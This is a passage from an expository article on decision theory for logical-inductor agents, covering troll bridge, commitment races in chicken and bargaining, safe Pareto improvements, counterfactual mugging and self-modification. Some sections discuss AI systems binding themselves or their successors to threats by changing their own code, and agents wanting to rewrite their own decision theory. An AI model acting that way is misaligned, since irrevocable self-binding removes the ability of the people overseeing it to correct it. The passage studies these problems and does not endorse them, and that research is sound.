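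Another commenter defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. The commenter argued that if someone who reasons in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense even a ball controls its consistency. The same would be true if an agent did something its own code implies it won't do. Demski replied that an agent can be unsure whether PA is consistent and still be certain that the ball won't do both, because PA proves that no statement is both true and false. He didn't find it absurd in itself that an agent might control PA's consistency, but it seemed absurd to him for an agent to be certain of an explosion in effect because it is certain of it, and agents that think this way get worse results.

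A third commenter argued that an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is still deciding, it should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed with this view, which is close to Eisenstat's diagnosis. The difficulty is defining what an action causes when the causes and effects are mathematical facts.

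### Ways across

One commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. A person at the bridge might reason, "I'm generally sensible, so I'll be fine," and walk across without thinking further. Demski replied that the agent would need a way to tell which thoughts to avoid, which is an unsolved problem. Because the proof is short, the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are still poor. If it wrongly decided that a line of thought was harmful, it would have no way to discover the mistake.

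The commenter also proposed that an agent that had found the proof could return to its earlier beliefs and reason in another direction. Demski thought this would cause new problems. Suppose a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever learns of this scheme. An agent that learns of it and then erases the thought no longer knows which action earns the reward, but the being will still punish it for taking any other.

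Demski's 2021 proposal changes how the agent evaluates actions. The agents that fail at the bridge evaluate crossing by adding "I cross" to what they know, as they would any new information, and seeing what follows. Eisenstat had used the troll bridge to argue for separate counterfactual expectations, which are beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an action that it doesn't calculate from conditional probabilities.

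These beliefs could be largely subjective. The main requirement would be that if the agent takes an action, the outcome matches what it expected from that action. Such an agent could have a proof that crossing leads to an explosion and still expect 10 from crossing, so line 2 of the probabilistic proof would fail.

But Demski also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that are certain to lose it money. Eisenstat eventually accepted this argument. It seems to lead back to conditional probabilities, and so to an agent that refuses to cross.

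Demski proposes that the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in every situation it actually meets, without the agent calculating one from the other. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. In the hypothetical case where PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because it expects a good result. This isn't a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone.

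So a proof that crossing is bad would not make crossing bad, and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive one. Since there is no such proof, the conditional expectation never falls. The two expectations agree, nobody can exploit the agent with bets, and the agent gets 10.

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, the person who had suggested that the agent stop thinking objected that an agent that still expects 10 from crossing after proving the opposite is ignoring conclusive evidence, and might go wrong elsewhere. Demski replied that any solution has to give up something like this, because an agent whose expectations follow every logical implication will refuse to cross. His agent would learn its counterfactual expectations from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges. If the proposal works, the agent will never see a proof that contradicts those expectations.

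A troll could also treat any gap between the two kinds of expectation as a bad reason for crossing. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide by conditional probabilities, and those who do would refuse to cross anyway. Nobody could then cross safely, so staying would be the right choice.

For the proposal to work, the agent's counterfactual expectations would have to approach its conditional ones as it learns, but not follow logic so closely that a proof could change them directly. Demski thought rules that meet both conditions probably exist, but as of 2021 he had not constructed an agent that follows them.

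## Chicken between two agents that both choose early

An agent that chooses its policy early has an advantage over a player who adapts to that policy. If both players choose early, neither has anything to adapt to, and each may commit to a policy that works only if the other gives way. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The agent's payoff comes first:

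| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Agent goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver should go straight if the other swerves, and swerve if the other goes straight. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, going straight earns 3(1 − q) and swerving earns 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. The two payoffs are equal at q = 1/2. Both drivers then average 1.5, and they crash in a quarter of their games.

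Unless the drivers crash, their payoffs add up to 4. They compete over how to divide it, and they lose all of it if both hold out for the larger share.

### Moving first in logical time

Suppose the agent chooses its policy after 19 steps of its market, while the other driver acts after 1,000,000 steps and plays its best reply. If the agent chooses "always go straight", the other driver foresees this and swerves, so the agent gets 3. If the agent chooses "do the opposite of the other driver", the other driver goes straight and the agent gets 1. By exploring over policies, the agent learns to choose "always go straight".

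The agent moves first in logical time, even if the other driver turns the wheel an hour earlier by the clock. One decision is earlier than another in logical time if the computation behind the later decision can take the earlier one as already settled. The other driver's million-step computation includes the agent's first 19 steps, so it can treat the agent's policy as a fact, but those 19 steps don't include the other driver's computation. An agent has to be later in logical time to predict another player, but in chicken the earlier player has the advantage.

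More computing power doesn't help a driver who adapts to the other's choice. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one reader pointed out that a human could beat the program that takes the action with the highest provable payoff, even if the program could simulate the human. The human goes straight, the program finds this out, and it swerves to avoid the crash. The program's proponent agreed, as long as the human assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Otherwise, the human would have to worry that the program might falsely prove that the human swerves.

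Suppose both drivers use policy selection. If both select after 19 steps, neither can see the other's selection. If most of the drivers encountered so far have adapted, the early market will rate "always go straight" highest, so both drivers will go straight and get 0. If one selects after 10 steps and the other after 19, the second can see the first's selection and swerve. Each designer therefore has a reason to pick a slower-growing f than the other's, although this means choosing with a less informed market.

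Demski argues that this conflict follows from what an updateless agent wants. It wants to be able to announce binding commitments first, so that everyone else has to react to them. But it also wants to know how the other player would respond to each possible commitment. Working this out takes time, and the other player may commit in the meantime.

The number of options also grows. A driver has two actions, four policies for responding to the other driver's action, 16 for responding to the other driver's choice among those four policies, and 65,536 for responding to the choice among those 16. Two players who try to outdo each other in this way have more policies to compare at each step and less time to compare them, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

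### Ignorance that two agents don't share

An updateless agent coordinates well with its own copies, as in the game with the red and blue rooms. If one copy drives the left car and another drives the right, both can settle on "the left car goes straight and the right car swerves" without communicating.

Two different agents can't rely on this, because each might settle on a sensible plan for both cars that doesn't match the other's. One might choose "the left car goes straight" and the other "the right car goes straight". If the first is in the left car and the second is in the right one, both go straight and crash.

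Demski applies the same point to moral theories that use a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. The idea assumes that everyone behind the veil has the same expectations. But people's expectations are similar mostly because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they set aside everything they have learned, they lose what made their expectations alike, and they can't find out what other people expect while they stay behind the veil.

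He suggests that agents might instead learn to be updateless. They would build the veil from what they know about the world, so that it reflects the real possibilities and is more likely to match other agents' veils. He isn't sure that this would help different agents coordinate.

### Choosing among equilibria

The players in chicken have to end up in the same equilibrium, and game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. In most accounts, players solve it by learning from repeated play, real or imagined. Demski finds it odd to use repetition to learn how to play a game once. If the game repeats, the players can also reward and punish each other, and they have no reason to ignore this.

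Once the drivers use the repetition, the folk theorem applies, so patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold it to. In chicken, a driver can always get at least 1 by swerving, so each driver's average must be above 1. One driver could get 2.9 and the other 1.1. The drivers could even crash in 49.5 percent of rounds and both swerve in the rest, for an average of 1.01 each. Neither would gain by avoiding a scheduled crash if the other would respond by going straight in every later round, because the driver who avoided the crash would then get at most 1 per round.

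Demski suggests that the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when players reason about each other as if the game were repeated. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each is better off hunting alone if the other won't join in.

As with programs that read each other, no policy is best against every opponent. Always going straight earns 3 against a driver who adapts and 0 against one who never swerves. A commenter on Demski's post suggested this as a simple proof that there is no best player of games with several equilibria. Someone objected in reply to starting from Nash equilibrium at all, because the concept assumes that players know which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when there are several.

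### What logical inductors settle into

Appel's theorem, in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, covers agents that play the same game every day and learn from their market prices instead of committing in advance. If they are of similar strength, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves form a correlated equilibrium. The proof adapts a 1997 result about players who forecast each other from past moves. For chicken, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

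1. Apart from exploration, a driver swerves only on days when its market gives at least a 50 percent chance that the other will go straight.
2. A logical inductor's prices match the frequencies in the long run. On days when it gives a 70 percent chance, for example, the other driver goes straight about 70 percent of the time.
3. So over all the days on which a driver swerves, the other goes straight at least half the time. Over all the days on which a driver goes straight, the other goes straight at most half the time.
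4. The same holds for the other driver. In chicken, these conditions define a correlated equilibrium.

The frequencies may keep drifting without ever settling. In that case, the theorem applies to every pattern they keep coming back to.

These conditions still allow many crashes. On days when the agent goes straight, the other driver must swerve at least half the time. The same is true with the roles reversed. Crashes therefore can't be more common than either of the outcomes in which only one driver goes straight, so they can happen on at most a third of days.

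| Long-run pattern | Share of crashes | Agent's average | Other driver's average | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always goes straight, other always swerves | 0 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Drivers take turns going straight | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both choose at random, 50/50 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Equal shares of crashes and of each driver going straight alone | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Yes |
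| Both always swerve | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |

Appel describes informally how two inductors might come to take turns. The first inductor's market has a very rich trader that pushes down the expected utility of swerving only on even-numbered days. The second has a similar trader that does this on odd-numbered days. Each inductor goes straight on the days its trader acts, and the other learns to swerve on those days. Each inductor then averages 2, compared with 1.5 in the random equilibrium.

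The pattern can survive after the traders run out of money, because an inductor crashes if it explores by going straight on the other's day. Appel thinks inductors will often fall into arbitrary habits like this one, but he has no proof. The habit depends on luck. If both traders had chosen even-numbered days, the drivers would have crashed on those days until exploration bankrupted the traders.

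The theorem assumes "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the long run, an agent's forecast of the other player's move doesn't depend on which move the agent assumes it will make. This assumption fails in the unequal version of matching pennies. A commenter asked whether Appel could prove that it holds in any interesting case, such as a game between identical players. The post doesn't contain such a proof.

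In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, so inductors that satisfy the assumption get 1 each. The identical programs that cooperated and got 2 each don't satisfy it, because each program treats its own move as evidence about the other's.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends the difficulty from chicken to bargaining and threats in general. Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, because giving in is better than having the threat carried out, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

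An agent deciding whether to commit faces another game of chicken. If it commits to going straight and the other driver waits, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both commit, both get 0. If we suppose that two drivers who both wait manage to agree on 2 each, the payoffs are the same as in the original game.

Let c be an agent's estimate of the probability that the other agent will commit. Committing earns 3(1 − c) on average and waiting earns c + 2(1 − c), so committing is better if c is below 1/2. At c = 0.2, committing earns 2.4 and waiting earns 1.8. If both agents start with this estimate, both commit and get 0, even though neither made a mistake given its prior. An agent that thought longer might notice that the other was reasoning the same way, but by then it might also have learned that the other had committed.

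An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, but it has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't help. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned about the other driver, the other driver can influence the decision, and otherwise the agent has in effect committed in ignorance.

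Commitments that look fair can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose two players can agree on any deal that gives the first x and the second 200 − 2x, with x between 50 and 100, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives the first player 50 and the second 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get, so each gets about 67. If the first player insists on 67 and the second on 100, they fight and get nothing, although each thinks it is resisting a bully.

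*The Commitment Races problem* answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters. Agents as a group gain from learning more before they commit, but each one gains from committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

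Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He replies that people can rarely bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code and might care less about its reputation. He calls the problem a serious possibility but says he isn't certain it will be a big one.

### Conditional commitments

One remedy is for each player to commit to an action that depends on the others' commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes this framework, which Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2010. Such commitments can make mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, as it is between programs that read each other's code.

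A driver in chicken could commit to swerving if the other driver has made the same commitment, and to going straight otherwise. If both do this, each gets 2. A driver who makes any other commitment faces an opponent who goes straight, and gets at most 1. The two commitments are therefore an equilibrium, for the same reason that two CliqueBots are.

The result assumes that the players can see each other's commitments and recognise them as compatible. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that revealing commitments or source code may be impractical. The game also has other equilibria, such as one driver committing to go straight and the other to swerve. If one driver asks for equal terms and the other insists on going straight, they crash. So the result shows that fair terms can be stable if both players choose them, but not that both players will choose them.

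Players may also commit before they can check what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may do this before either learns of the other's commitment. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems.

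### Making a clash less costly

The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The players might, for example, make the same demands as before but agree to do something less destructive if those demands are incompatible. They don't have to agree on what is fair.

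In chicken, the drivers could install a device that stops both cars just before a crash, so each driver gets 1, the same as for swerving, instead of 0. If they drive as before, nothing else changes.

However, the device may change how they drive. With it, going straight earns 3 if the other driver swerves and 1 if not, while swerving earns 2 or 1, so a driver loses nothing by going straight. Two drivers who would have both swerved and earned 2 each might now both go straight and earn 1 each. A driver therefore has reason to accept the device only if it won't make the other driver more aggressive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposes two ways to define this condition and leaves open which is needed.

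DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use the same safe Pareto improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. The agenda lists several assumptions that need more work, including those about what the agents believe about each other and whether they can verify what another agent would have done in different circumstances. It is also unclear how well the incentives hold up if one agent commits first, the situation that creates a commitment race.

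In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that others can verify afterwards. In one version, the players play a substitute game with tokens and commit to how its outcome will be turned into a real one. In some cases, they found efficient algorithms for determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. Other cases are NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the games get larger.

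### Revising a commitment

An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility it had never considered. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed that the agent should then work out what prior it ought to have had at the start, and switch to the policy that would have been best according to that prior.

In one example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and plays the best reply to it. She commits to always going straight and expects a payoff of 3. Then she sees the other driver going straight, and considers for the first time that some drivers might go straight whatever her policy is.

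Let p be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned to meeting such a reckless driver. With the payoffs used here, her expected payoff from always going straight is 3(1 − p), because the normal driver swerves and the reckless one crashes into her. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver goes straight, she gets 1, because both kinds of driver then go straight. The second policy is better if p is above 2/3. In Macé and colleagues' version, a crash is much worse and the threshold is 1/10.

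If Alice decides that p should have been 3/4, she swerves. An agent that ignored the new possibility would crash into the reckless driver. But a normal driver can exploit Alice's willingness to consider it. He foresees that going straight will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve, so he goes straight and gets 3, and she gets 1.

Macé and colleagues use this example to show that an agent can't always have two desirable properties at once: following the best policy according to its revised prior, and being safe from opponents who exploit its growing awareness. Their definitions of these properties are partly informal, but they say an existing mathematical framework can make the first one rigorous. They prefer an agent that follows the best policy, even if it is sometimes exploited.

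A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. *Open-minded updatelessness* replies that Alice gives up no expected value by the standard of the prior she now thinks she should have had. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) also supports the approach. Open-mindedness helps an agent recover from a commitment it made in ignorance, but it doesn't remove the pressure to commit early. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

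### Would capable agents coordinate?

Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid these problems by refusing to reward bullies. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands, from the prisoner's dilemma with a hold-out, also works in chicken. An agent that considers 2 each fair swerves with probability 0.65 against a driver committed to going straight. That driver gets 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 on average, less than the fair 2, so a driver who foresees this policy does better by agreeing to equal terms.

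The agent gets 0.65 on average against a committed driver, compared with 1 if it always swerved. Some drivers would go straight against an agent that gives in. Suppose a share y of them can't be deterred, and the rest settle for equal terms, which give the agent 2. The rule then earns 0.65y + 2(1 − y) on average, which is more than 1 if y is below about 74 percent. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends on how many of these drivers committed without foreseeing it.

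A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* argued that agents using logical decision theories would solve the problem by adopting policies of this type, which would make it irrational for anyone to threaten them. DiGiovanni replied that the threatener may have expected a different policy, so committing to the threat can have been a reasonable gamble even if the threat is irrational against the policy the agent actually has.

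It is also uncertain whether greater intelligence makes coordination easier. More capable agents find better ways to reach an agreement, but each also finds better ways to get a larger share.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have no need to hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can decide when to look. To limit the damage if the commitments clash, each agent would punish the other in proportion to the overlap.

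In the post's example, two agents divide a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus half a percentage point for every point by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 51 percent, each gets 47 percent. If both demand d percent, with d between 50 and 67, each gets 200 − 3d percent. With DiGiovanni's demands of 60 percent, each would get 20 percent, so the method works well only if the demands are already close to compatible.

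Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. By the post's reasoning, the exception doesn't hurt the agent, because it can't have encouraged anyone who didn't know about it. But if agents add it, committing blindly to an extreme demand may again be advantageous, and the race may start over.

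## Counterfactual mugging and how early to choose

In chicken, an agent chooses early to get ahead of another player. Counterfactual mugging has no such rival, and all that matters is whether the agent chooses before it learns one particular fact. The problem therefore isolates the one part of policy selection that the designer has to supply, the function f(n), which sets how much computation the agent does before it chooses a policy.

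Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem with an ordinary coin. Omega, an honest being who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid after tails. Omega plays the game once, and the agent first hears of it after the coin has landed tails.

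Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs 100 dollars and brings nothing in return, so an agent that chooses its action at that point refuses. Had the agent known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it ever refused Omega, which would have made paying the cheaper option. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late.

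A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem receives a million dollars, whereas an agent that pays Omega loses 100 dollars, and the gain that justified its policy belongs to a case that didn't happen. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a theory in which the agent likewise doesn't take some observations into account, and argues that this is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. But Barnett's agent has unlimited computing power, so it is never uncertain about mathematics.

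A mathematical fact can replace the coin if the agent is uncertain about it. In decision number n, Omega asks for 100 dollars if the nth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid had it been even. Since the digit has only one possible value, an odd digit makes the payment depend on what the agent would have done in an impossible situation. Omega can avoid this difficulty by fixing the reward before anyone has computed the digit, using a forecast of what the agent will do if the digit turns out to be even.

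### How much the early market may know

Let x be the early market's price for "the digit is even". The policy of paying when asked is then worth

10,000(1 − x) − 100x = 10,000 − 10,100x

| Early price of "the digit is even" | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,950 |
| 0.9 | 910 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | −89.90 |

The agent selects paying as long as x is below 100/101, or about 99 percent, so it can pay even when the early market has a good deal of information about the digit. But if the early market has already computed that the digit is even, x is close to 1 and the agent selects refusing. Demski concludes that policy selection converges to paying as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute in f(n) steps.

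Suppose the digit takes 1,000 steps to compute. An agent that chooses its policy after 19 steps and acts after 1,000,000 steps will pay, even though it knows by then that the digit is even. If the digit takes only 10 steps to compute, the same agent refuses to pay.

A designer who wants the agent to pay in the 10-step case can choose a slower f. The table compares three functions, rounded down.

| f(n) | Steps before the choice in decision 1,000,000 | First decision with 19 steps before the choice |
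|---|---|---|
| √n | 1,000 | 361 |
| log₂ n | 19 | 524,288 |
| log₂ log₂ n | 4 | A number with about 158,000 digits |

With the slowest function, the agent pays in the 10-step case too. But it then uses a four-step market to choose its policy in every other problem, and the logical induction criterion guarantees almost nothing about prices that early. A market that treats an easy digit as undecided will also treat many easily refuted claims as possible, so Demski regards paying over easier facts as a trade-off. The agent also takes much longer to converge to reasonable policies.

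Even a slow f keeps working only if the digits get harder as n grows. If Omega used the same digit in every decision and f kept growing, the early market would eventually compute that digit, just as it eventually finds the argument against crossing the troll bridge.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument that seems to require an agent to pay even when the relevant fact is easy to work out from the start. Suppose an AI system can write a program to face Omega in its place and only has to decide whether that program pays. This choice amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the millionth digit of π is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI accepts the bet before it knows the digit, consistency seems to require it to keep paying even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

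A commenter on that post replied that the fact has to be hard relative to the agent. No agent would have committed to paying Omega over whether 1 equals 1, because it would have known the answer before it could commit. This excludes trivial facts, but it doesn't settle how much an agent may work out before its commitments start to count.

Stuart Armstrong suggested having the agent look for problems like this one at the very beginning and decide as soon as it detects one. Demski answered that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise such a problem or decide sensibly about it. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use. An agent has to work out how its action should depend on each fact, which is what a policy specifies.

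### A bit that the predictor does not know

Before Demski proposed policy selection, Garrabrant had described a similar problem as the second of his two obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and each day it learns a random bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor won't learn until much later. The predictor is otherwise far more powerful and can work out what the agent would do for either value of the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. With a reward of 100, the policies compare as follows:

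| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0, otherwise the 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that compares single actions after seeing the bit ends up always taking the 10. When the bit is 0, no reward is available, so taking the 10 is better by 5. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which it can no longer affect, so taking the 10 is again better by 5. Garrabrant made the predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration, so the exploration problem in his earlier example is not the cause of the agent's failure here.

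He compares the problem to keeping secrets. If someone refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide, their refusal gives them away. To protect the secrets they may have one day, they also have to refuse when they have none, and accept seeming unfriendly. Garrabrant says that poker is all about this. If a player bets heavily only on strong hands, everyone else soon starts to fold, so the player must sometimes bet heavily on a weak hand to get paid for a strong one.

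An agent that hasn't yet seen the bit, but knows it will take the 10 either way, would like to commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0. It therefore wants to replace its own decision theory, which Garrabrant considers a bad sign for any such theory.

A conventional Bayesian agent starts with one probability distribution and updates it on each observation, so it can solve this problem by going back to the distribution it held before it saw the bit and using that to choose a policy. A logical inductor can't do this, because its prices don't come from updating a fixed distribution. They change as traders win and lose money and as new traders enter the market, and the first prices cover only a few statements.

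Garrabrant mentions an attempt to supply the missing prior, the universal inductor, which doesn't work for this purpose because it represents uncertainty about which axioms are true, not about what a calculation will return. After seeing enough digits of π, it predicts the later ones without being given them. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) tried another substitute, which depends on already having a working theory of logical counterfactuals.

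Policy selection needs neither a prior nor such a theory, because it uses prices that the market actually had after f(n) steps. If the bit arrives later than that, the agent can select the policy worth 57.5. The designer must choose f(n) to be early enough to precede the bit but late enough for the prices to be reasonable.

### Letting an earlier market choose how to choose

Demski asked whether there was a principled way to avoid the chaos of a very early market without using knowledge the agent should ignore. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, in which the agent would run its market for f(f(n)) steps and use those prices to decide how the market at step f(n) should choose the policy.

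If f is the base-2 logarithm, then in decision 1,000,000 a four-step market would instruct a 19-step market. This could help with a digit that takes 10 steps to compute. Four steps are too few to compute the digit, so the four-step market could instruct the agent to pay Omega and leave everything else to the better-informed 19-step market. But four steps would have to be enough to identify these as good instructions. A third level would have only two steps, and a fourth only one.

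Martín Soto, who had tried such hierarchies in his own work, replied that extra levels help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off. Each level gives the agent more protection from facts it would be better off not using, but makes it rely on a market that has learned less. He argued that no general solution is possible, because the agent can choose a market that has learned too little or too much. To stop in the right place, it must already know which facts it wants to learn, which takes either long thought about those facts or lucky starting beliefs.

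Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. An AI system that disregards too many facts could give control to beings that people don't think exist, because it still treats them as possible. One that disregards too few could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. Soto agreed that the answer has to come from the human prior and the problems we actually face, since he doesn't expect a theorem to provide it.

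### Learning when to be updateless

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* changes the mugging so that Omega comes back every week and asks for another 100 dollars based on the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars every week. Judged by the agent's expectations before the toss, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has given away 10,000 dollars. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to lose confidence by then, especially if a digit of π replaces the coin.

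The usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega also assumes that nothing else in their priors affects whether paying is the better policy. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and otherwise meets Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent.

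Demski's Lizard World illustrates the same point with an agent that already knows where it is. The agent's prior gave it an equal chance of being on Earth or on a planet of lizards, who reward visitors whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. The agent has since learned that it is on Earth, but if it still chooses by its prior, it refuses Omega whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than 4,950 dollars. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior includes many possible worlds like the lizards' planet.

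One remedy Demski describes is Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but with a prior updated on everything it had observed by an earlier time g(t), where g grows without limit. Suppose g(t) is half of t and the agent learns in week 10 that the coin landed tails. It pays until week 20 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent can keep paying, because the latest result is always too recent to be included in the prior. The function g serves much the same purpose as f, so somebody still has to choose it.

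Another possibility is to keep the decision theory and restrict the prior, so that the agent's actions in one possible world have only a limited effect on what it gets in another. Demski doesn't know whether such a prior can still be broad enough to learn from. He also sketches a scheme in which the hypotheses in a prior bargain with each other over the agent's policy. As part of a larger deal, a hypothesis might accept one loss of 100 dollars for another's sake without accepting an endless series of them. He admits that the scheme needs to be worked out properly.

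Demski argues for some kind of learning because people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. He imagines designers who have a perfect description of human values and want to give an AI system the human prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the system to find out which one is right and use it. If the system were updateless about that question too, it would compromise between the two forever, even if the wrong candidate led to policies that people would consider catastrophic.

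Demski stops short of endorsing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. An imaginary critic in his post objects that an agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. He replies that, as far as he knew in 2024, nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is either.

### Would the agent keep its policy?

After 19 steps, the agent regards paying Omega as a gamble worth 4,950 dollars, but after 1,000,000 steps it regards paying as a loss of 100 dollars. Demski doesn't think either view is the correct one. An outside observer can imagine how different agents would do in the same problem and compare them, but an agent inside the problem finds only one set of facts. It can recover something like the observer's view by going back to a stage when it knew less. On his account, there is a series of such views, one for each amount of computing.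 Some have most of the features we would want from a theory of "what would happen if", but none stands out as right.

An agent might therefore regret at a later stage what it chose at an earlier one. Demski considers an agent that selects one policy for a series of actions and asks whether that policy would ever replace itself with another. He thinks one could probably prove that it would not, if the policies have limited running time. The agent could look up what the late market expects a rival policy to do, and do that instead of switching to the rival.

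Demski doesn't find this very satisfying, since the agent stays consistent because it is locked into its policy. That policy may or may not be clever enough to borrow from better ones. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be content with its own way of deciding, and he doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

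In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove some results, which they present as mathematical sketches, about when updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each policy that includes such actions has an "effective policy" with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act just as the rewired robot would have.

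Their theorem about UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, assumes only one thing about the agent's situation, that a policy's utility depends on its outward behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes self-modification itself. A self-modifying policy is then worth as much as its effective policy, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. In the mugging, for example, an agent that could modify itself to pay can also pay without modifying itself.

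This doesn't show much about trust, because the agent settles everything in one computation and has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do more computation when a situation arises. Demski and colleagues therefore want results that satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, under which an agent can trust its later self without predicting exactly what it will do.

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses each action separately. But an agent that uses it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the game with the red and blue rooms, and then has a reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1. One can rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem from this assumption but call the assumption bold and unjustifiable.

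Their main theorem says that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five more specific assumptions:

1. Each self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
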